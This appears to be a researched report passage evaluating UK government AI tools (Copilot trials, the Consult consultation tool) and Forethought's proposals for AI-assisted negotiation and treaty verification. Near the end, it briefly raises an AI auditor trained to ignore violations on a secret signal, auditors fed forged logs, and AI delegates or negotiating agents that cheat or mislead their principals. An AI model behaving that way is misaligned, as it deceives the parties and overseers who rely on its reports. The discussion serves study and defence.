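The Government Digital Service's headline finding was a time saving of 26 minutes per working day, while the Department for Business and Trade reported no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive. However, the department's diaries contain savings of a similar size. Multiplying the adjusted saving for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded it gives about 610 hours for 300 people, or roughly 25 minutes each per working day. The close match may be a coincidence, because the figure would be nearly an hour without the adjustments. The department warns against comparing its results with those of other departments, because their methods and aims differed.

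The studies differ more in what they tried to find out. The cross-government survey mainly asked people how much time they had saved. The department also asked users what they did with the time. Some said they spent it on policy and strategy, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. Six colleagues without Copilot had not noticed the users getting more done. But measuring productivity was "not a key aim" of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it, so its finding doesn't show that Copilot failed to make staff more productive.

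The department gave about 30 per cent of its licences to randomly chosen staff, so it could have compared their work with that of similar colleagues who weren't chosen. Instead it relied mainly on diaries, 82 per cent of which came from volunteers.

### Consult and the disability benefits consultation

British governments often consult the public before changing a law or policy. The Incubator estimates that central government receives about 23 million answers to consultation questions a year and that analysing them by hand takes 75,000 working days, or roughly 90 seconds per answer.

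Consult divides the work between software and officials. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes how it handled a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on reforming health and disability benefits:

1. A topic model, a program that finds subjects recurring across many texts, suggests themes for each question.
2. Officials who know the policy add, edit or remove themes.
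3. A language model reads every response and assigns one or more of the approved themes to it.
4. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears and lets officials read the original responses.

To test the third step, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. They saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ticks if they disagreed.

The Incubator measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when themes are missed or wrongly assigned. Suppose a reviewer finds themes A and C in a response, but Consult finds only A. The one theme Consult found is right, which scores 1, but it found only half of the themes present, which scores 0.5. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 / (1/1 + 1/0.5), or about 0.67.

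Consult's agreement score with a single reviewer averaged 0.816, and the reviewer left its themes unchanged for 73 per cent of responses. Two people reviewing the same responses scored 0.710 against each other and chose identical themes 65 per cent of the time. The Incubator concludes that Consult agreed with people more than they agreed with one another.

This comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers were correcting its answers instead of choosing themes from scratch. Suppose two reviewers each independently accept Consult's themes 80 per cent of the time. Consult then matches each reviewer 80 per cent of the time, but both reviewers accept its themes only 64 per cent of the time. They will match each other less often than they match Consult unless they make many of the same corrections. A tired reviewer who accepts every theme would give Consult a perfect score. Officials also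 gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases of the test, so the later figure of 0.816 may partly reflect a clearer list of themes.

Consult's scores on responses from a campaign website varied widely between phases. When two people reviewed each response, Consult scored about 0.46 against one and 0.42 against the other, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. Better themes or less demanding reviewers could explain the increase. A fairer test would have people assign themes without seeing Consult's choices.

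Consult has done similarly well in other consultations, measured by the same kind of score. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports scores of 0.79 and 0.82 on a call for views about the water industry, compared with 0.74 when people were compared with each other.

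### Errors that would matter politically

Most of Consult's mistakes would not change a summary of the main complaints. In the benefits consultation, the reviewers' corrections moved the average theme by half a place in the rankings, and only four of 140 themes moved by more than two places. The share of responses that fitted no theme was almost the same for people with a disability (4.41 per cent) and without one (4.39 per cent).

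The Incubator for AI's ranking test left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the responses to a question. For a question with 5,000 responses, this could exclude an objection made by 200 people. A rare objection may be the most valuable one. If ten people with an unusual illness point out that a new rule would accidentally end their benefits, officials need to know, even though the theme would rank near the bottom. Consult also seems more likely to miss a point than to add a false one, since reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed.

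The F1 score counts all mistaken themes equally, even though some mistakes have worse political consequences than others. Missing a passing complaint about a form does little harm, but recording a claimant's fear of losing money as support for the reform could embarrass a minister. If that happened often, it could give campaigners grounds to challenge the whole exercise.

DSIT states in its public record of Consult that the tool "does not make any policy decisions". That is true, but a minister who sees only a ranked list will probably focus mostly on the top. Officials can still read the original responses on the dashboard if something prompts them to look.

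Checking Consult's themes took a median of 19 seconds per response, though much longer for long responses, so reviewing them all might still be quicker than the usual method. Officials would save far more time by not checking individual responses, but then Consult's mistakes would go uncorrected. Savings so far are modest, with the Incubator for AI saying that tests on 26 live consultations saved over half a million pounds, or about £20,000 each. Its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the existing method can cost up to £100,000 per consultation and that Consult can't currently take on new consultations.

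### Skills, records and old systems

The government expects digital technology and AI to save £45 billion a year. But the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, says in its 2026 report *Effective government workforce planning is key* that the government needs a clearer picture of its shortages in digital, data and AI skills before it can recruit and train the right people. Departmental training may not be enough. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it, while attending the department's sessions made little difference to satisfaction. This may be because people who already liked Copilot were more willing to teach themselves.

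Staff also need to know what they are allowed to do. Some Copilot users at the department avoided it because they were unsure which information was too sensitive to use with it. *Back civil servants to ‘rewire Whitehall’, report urges*, from the civil service union FDA, describes a survey of 2,067 civil servants. Only 29 per cent said anyone had consulted them about AI at work. Nearly half were at least moderately concerned about its use, but only 3 per cent gave an example of something that had gone wrong.

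Poor records limit an assistant that answers from a department's own files. Copilot can retrieve any document its user has permission to open, including confidential files that someone may have forgotten to restrict. Most organisations in the cross-government trial blocked its internet access, so it relied on their own files and could base a new briefing on an outdated policy paper. Some users at the Department for Business and Trade wanted AI that connected to departmental systems, because an assistant inside Word can do little with records held in a separate database.

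Missing data also makes the tools harder to test. Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, observes that public bodies often lack sets of questions with good, correct answers for checking a language model. Departments have less freedom to experiment than most companies. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, has to pay millions of people on time and protect their personal data while it tries anything new.

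### Whether anyone measured better decisions

None of these evaluations of Copilot or Consult measured whether officials or ministers made better policy decisions. The closest was the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), which surveyed both users and non-users. According to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, the evaluation estimated that Copilot raised users' ratings of the quality of their own work by 0.49 points. But the department did not allocate licences at random or survey staff before the trial, so the users may have rated their work more highly to begin with. Even if Copilot did improve their work, for example by making memos clearer, the policies they recommended may not have been any better.

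Elsewhere in government, the usual measure is still time saved. Probation officers now use an AI tool called Justice Transcribe to take meeting notes, and the Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service estimate that it will save 450,000 hours a year, according to the National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*. Officers also say, again from their own impressions, that they can pay more attention to the person in front of them, which might help them notice a problem sooner.

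The best evidence of improved results comes from a different kind of AI, a machine-learning model at the Department for Work and Pensions. It identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports that the department estimates this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears. The figure is the department's own, but it measures whether families get their money, not just whether staff finish sooner. This is also much easier to measure than the effect of a policy, because the department can tell within weeks whether a payment has arrived.

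A ministry could test Consult's effect on policy advice more directly. It could add 20 rare but important objections to a set of old consultation responses, then randomly assign some officials to use Consult and others to read the responses as usual. Each official would write advice for a minister, and assessors who didn't know which method the official had used would count how many of the 20 objections the advice addressed.

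## Proposed AI tools for foresight, negotiation and verification

Most AI tools in British government departments help officials do their existing work faster. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, want AI to do things that governments now do badly or can't do at all, such as confirming, without seeing a rival's secrets, that the rival is keeping a promise.

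In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose building some AI tools sooner than the market would. Although they regard rapid AI progress as the greatest source of existential risk, they think these tools would reduce it. Some would help people foresee problems and work out what is true. Others would help rival groups reach and keep agreements, or deal with a particular danger, for example by automating alignment research or detecting attempts to make a pandemic virus.

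### Why a few months might matter

Companies will build many of these tools anyway once AI models are good enough, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect to bring any of them forward by decades. They think a tool with obvious customers might arrive only weeks or a few months sooner, but one that few companies have reason to build might arrive many months or even years sooner.

Even a short gain could matter if it changes the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose that AI will be able to help a state hide a large training run in 24 months, and that tools for detecting the run would ordinarily arrive in 27. Developing the tools four months faster would close the gap. If they would ordinarily arrive in 60 months, the same gain would still leave a gap of 32 months. The argument for speeding up these tools is therefore strongest when a danger and its remedy are due at about the same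 time, but nobody can reliably say which ones are. Delay also matters because models improve so fast. If METR's faster trend continued, the best models would handle tasks four times as long after six months, so a tool built on six-month-old models could be far weaker than one built on current models.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four ways to speed up a chosen application. For an AI negotiator, builders could collect examples of good negotiation and write a test that scores the negotiator's deals, since developers can train a model against a score. They could improve its scaffolding, the software that divides a task into steps and gives the model tools. The next model may make this work obsolete, but it could still be worth doing if it helps during a critical period. Builders could also persuade AI companies and governments to give the application more computing power, or remove barriers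 to its use, such as a confusing interface or poor privacy.

A small team can do much of this work without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous application often requires wide agreement. This is a practical advantage, but it also means nobody else has to agree that the tool the team chooses is safe.

### Two developers who would both rather slow down

Forethought has since published a series of design sketches. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) presents them as a way towards a more controlled AI transition. Three of the sketches could help if two AI companies or two states were willing to slow their AI development together, but neither wanted to slow down alone. The table shows one side's results, using invented values.

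| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow down** | 4 | 0 |
| **You race** | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that your rival will slow down is *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. Two developers who each put the chance at 60 per cent would both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if they both slowed down.

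This is a version of the stag hunt, in which more and less intelligent students cooperated equally well. Each developer lacks reliable information about the other, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states may refuse to restrain themselves for the same reason.

### Tracking who keeps their word

A developer could start by checking whether its rival usually tells the truth. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes how software could do this for any public figure or organisation:

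1. The software collects the person's or organisation's past public statements.
2. It picks out particular claims, dates them and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises.
3. A language model compares the facts with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the speaker did.
4. The software combines the results into a rating for each kind of claim, and users can look up how it reached them.

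Forethought thinks this is more or less feasible now and reports that early prototypes exist. Checking 500 claims at 2,000 tokens each would take a million tokens. This would cost $10 to $100 at the price Forethought assumes for a similar tool, which is 1 to 10 cents per thousand tokens. That is trivial for a government but too much for most people to spend on every politician they read about. When a claim is vague, the software could average its score over the plausible interpretations. It could also record who deletes old statements, so people can't improve their ratings by removing their mistakes.

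In the worked case, a good record might raise the estimate from 60 per cent to above two thirds. But developers make few promises of this kind. If a company has kept nine out of ten, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. A company could also keep 95 trivial promises, break five important ones and score 95 per cent. Publishing safety reports on time is weak evidence that a company would give up the lead in AI.

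Public trust is harder to build than the software. Unreliable people have an incentive to attack the ratings and might set up rival ones, while others might sue. Forethought suggests publishing the full method, which would let outsiders find errors but might also show companies which promises to make to improve their ratings.

The nearest working equivalent is on X, which now lets AI systems write Community Notes to check individual posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with 86 per cent growth in the number of notes shown, mostly on posts for which no human had proposed a note. In a separate field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters found 13 per cent of one AI system's notes helpful and 1 per cent unhelpful, compared with 18 per cent and 4 per cent of human notes.

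Forethought hoped AI notes would appear much faster, before a false post spread. In the field test, successful AI notes took a median of 7.4 hours to be approved, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI was also at a disadvantage because it could not submit notes as early, so its notes collected fewer ratings. So far, AI has helped Community Notes cover more posts but hasn't clearly made it faster.

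### Negotiating without revealing your limits

Even developers who trust each other have to agree on terms. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system in which each side has an AI delegate that reads the background documents and asks its own side about anything unclear. The delegates then talk to a neutral AI mediator, which can receive confidential information from each side without revealing it to the other. The mediator looks for deals that both sides would like, and each delegate takes the proposals back to its own side and explains the compromises. People can then accept a proposal or ask for more.

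Suppose the first developer would accept a pause of up to nine months, and the second thinks a pause of less than five months is useless. Any length from five to nine months would suit both, but each fears that if it reveals its limit, the other will exploit it. If both tell the mediator their true limits and the mediator picks the midpoint, they get seven months.

But honesty may not be in their interest. If the first developer claims that it can accept no more than six months, the midpoint falls to five and a half, which it prefers. If the second also exaggerates and demands at least eight, the mediator finds no overlap and they lose a deal that would have suited both. Forethought accepts that, according to impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes benefit from lying unless the system gives up many good deals. It hopes to design mediators that make lying either rarely worthwhile or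 hard to benefit from.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compares an AI system with professional mediators in two experiments where people prepared to negotiate over several issues. Participants reported roughly as much trust in the AI as in the human mediators, and as much confidence of reaching a good agreement. The AI's error in inferring their preferences was 36 per cent lower than the human mediators'. These results come from one scenario and don't show that the parties went on to reach better deals.

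A treaty would demand much more. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and that nobody knows how to make an AI delegate reliably serve its user's real interests. A delegate might please a minister with a deal that looks good at first but has a weak inspection clause. Some decisions also require moral judgement. In Open Knowledge Foundation's *Peacemaking and conflict mediation* (2026), Miloš Strugar argues that people can't delegate such decisions to AI, and gives the example of whether to negotiate with war criminals when this may be the only way to stop violence. Whether to delay new medicines to reduce the risk from AI is a similar question.

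Finding acceptable terms could remove one obstacle for the two developers, but both will still race if each thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the other will keep the deal.

### Inspecting without taking the secrets home

The remaining obstacle is verification. A developer may be willing to prove that it has slowed down but not to show its rival the code and training methods that would help the rival overtake it. Forethought's sketch of confidential monitoring has four steps:

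1. Both sides agree on an AI auditor and the exact questions it must answer, such as whether either has trained a model above a certain size since the agreement began.
2. The auditor examines the records of the side under inspection and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
3. It reports its answers to both sides, along with how complete its access was and whether anyone seemed to be misleading it.
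4. The operator deletes the records from the auditor's servers.

A rival would then learn that a developer had complied, but not how the developer trains its models. Cryptography can already prove some facts without revealing the data behind them. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable AI model could act as a trusted go-between for tasks that are currently infeasible with cryptography alone. They would restrict the model's inputs and outputs and prevent it from remembering anything between tasks.

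Both sides also need to know that the auditor is the one they agreed on. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner and produces evidence of which program ran. The proposal sets six requirements: the system should do its task correctly, keep the data secret, remain useful for other tasks, provide evidence that is hard to tamper with, add little computing overhead, and work for several parties. According to the paper, only its own design meets all six, among those it compares.

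But such evidence shows only that the right program processed the records, not that the records were genuine or complete. A state could run the right program on forged logs, or leave a secret data centre out of the records. Forethought lists confidential monitoring last among its six coordination tools, which it orders roughly by how achievable they are. It also proposes early work on systems that can detect when someone has put them in a fake environment.

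Human inspectors could do some of the verification that technical tools can't yet do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical methods aren't yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. Nuclear inspectors already work under rules that protect industrial secrets. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each run their own verification, and both would get all the information the treaty's technical body received. Each state could then have experts it trusted check the evidence, but it would also have to trust the other state with more information than a confidential auditor would reveal.

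An imperfect inspection can still help the two developers. Suppose it clears a compliant developer 95 per cent of the time and catches a cheating one half the time. A developer that was 60 per cent confident that its rival was complying would be 74 per cent confident after a clean report (0.57 / 0.77), enough to make slowing down the better choice. If the inspection caught only one cheat in five, confidence would rise to 64 per cent, and both would still race. The developers could arrange the first inspection during a short trial pause, before either had given up much.

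Inspection has to be much better if undetected cheating pays more than cooperating. Suppose two rivals agree to slow down, and cooperating is worth 4 to each. Racing while the other slows down is worth 5, but a cheat who is caught gets only 2 because the rival resumes racing. Cheating then pays less than cooperating, on average, only if the chance of being caught is more than one in three. If cheating could win a decisive lead worth 20, that chance would have to be at least 89 per cent, and inspectors would have to catch the cheat before the lead became permanent.

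### The fellowship and other early projects

Several funders now pay people to build such tools. The Future of Life Foundation's *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered fellows $25,000 to $50,000 to spend 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, working on pilot tools for coordination and for finding out what is true. The foundation later set aside about $200,000 for a competition, described in *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, whose main criterion was whether an entry would help someone reason better about a difficult case.

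*Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to help AI agents deal securely with one another when they can't assume the others are honest. ARIA plans a physical arena in which agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments and selling real products. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, it should open in early 2027. The arena could reveal how negotiating agents cheat and fail while the losses are still small, though companies selling products have less to gain from deceiving inspectors than rival states do.

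The Future of Life Foundation also supported an experiment on whether AI can influence opinion in a desirable way. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared conversations with AI to deliberative polls, which measure the opinions of a representative group of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it and question experts. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six AI models, three quarters of them about policy and the rest about travel, as a control.

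Across 65 proposals, people who discussed policy with an AI tended to change their views in the same direction as participants in four earlier deliberative polls. The control group showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects, so there was little sign that any one company's AI was pushing users in a direction of its own. But the deliberative polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the AI conversations didn't narrow it. People may need to meet their opponents, or at least hear from them, before they move closer together. An AI that briefed two rival developers separately might therefore inform both without increasing their trust in each other.

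Hewitt and colleagues warn that a similar change of opinion doesn't prove similar reasoning, and they advise against training models to match the benchmark. None of these projects has measured whether governments or AI companies reach better agreements with such tools.

### Collusion and concentrated power

If two AI companies could agree confidentially to slow down, they could also agree secretly to raise prices or resist regulation. Forethought raises this danger, and also warns that crime rings and coup plotters could use the same tools. Plotters now have to worry that one of them will back out or betray the others. A confidential auditor could assure each of them that the rest were doing their part, just as it could for two cautious developers.

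Small groups might also benefit before the public does. They can already identify their common interests more easily, and negotiation tools that need a lot of computing power would favour the rich. Conspirators only need each other's agreement, so they could use the tools sooner than governments negotiating a treaty, which has to pass through ministries and legislatures that adopt technology slowly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or commit humanity to choices it later regrets.

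Community Notes is a milder example of concentrated power. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* warns that influence over the system is passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. X's Keith Coleman told Indicator that people clearly value the AI notes. Human raters still limit what the bots can publish, but a confidential treaty auditor would not have a crowd of raters checking its work.

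Forethought replies that better coordination would also help the rest of society resist such plots, and may be close to necessary for a safe AI transition. It adds that someone will build these tools anyway, so careful people should get involved early and influence the design. This argument supports influencing the design more strongly than it supports hurrying, because building a dangerous tool sooner leaves less time to prepare for its misuse. Forethought accepts that it is still unclear which versions do more good than harm. One safeguard would be to make AI companies disclose the terms of any confidential agreement to a regulator, even if the data behind it stayed private.

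Another of Forethought's sketches would use similar technology to make institutions more accountable. An oversight body's AI would compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and report discrepancies without publishing the records. Forethought cites the British Post Office scandal, in which the Horizon IT system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, and thinks these could have been avoided. Existing watchdogs could use a simple version now on records they are already allowed to see. Continuous access to more records would probably require new laws, which the institutions might oppose.

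### Whether people could trust the tools and would use them

An AI auditor would judge whether anyone had built AI that a treaty forbids, and one of the treaty's parties might have made the auditor. Forethought suggests checking for bias with "flip tests", which change who is involved in a scenario and leave everything else the same. The United States and China could give a proposed auditor the same training records twice, labelled American once and Chinese once, and reject it if its verdict changed. This would catch simple favouritism but could miss an auditor whose makers had trained it to ignore violations only when it saw a secret signal. Each side could reduce that risk by running its own auditor on the same records and sending any disagreement between the auditors to human inspectors.

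Officials could also become too dependent on the tools. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes making forecasts as easy to get as web search results, and "scenario planning on tap", in which people ask an AI to explore what might follow from a decision. A reader with experience of scenario planning objected that its main value often comes from making decision-makers think about the future together. Officials who received four scenarios from a computer might overlook options that someone with inside knowledge would have suggested. Like forecasters, they might also lose skill through lack of practice.

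The leaders who most need advice may not want it. A politician who has already decided to race won't ask for a forecast of the dangers, and a company that breaks its promises has no reason to consult a record of them. Forethought answers that a few experts can use a tool for everyone's benefit, much as people rely on weather satellites without looking at the data. Journalists and regulators could use reliability ratings this way without the company's consent, but a confidential audit requires both sides to let the auditor in. Still, a refusal would be informative if a developer willing to slow down would have accepted the terms.

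### Whether better tools would speed up AI as well

Work on risk-reducing tools could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner, and how much sooner depends on the method. A better interface for arms inspectors would do almost nothing to help a company build its next model, and computing power used for treaty verification isn't available for building more powerful AI. Scaffolding is riskier because software that helps an AI carry out a long investigation may also help it carry out long research projects. Data for automating alignment research could likewise help companies automate the rest of their research.

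If a project brought inspection tools forward by six months and dangerous AI by one month, inspectors would gain five months. If it brought both forward by six months, inspectors would gain nothing, and governments would have six months less to negotiate a treaty. Tools for negotiation and verification are therefore probably safer to speed up than automated research, although automated alignment research is also on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's list.
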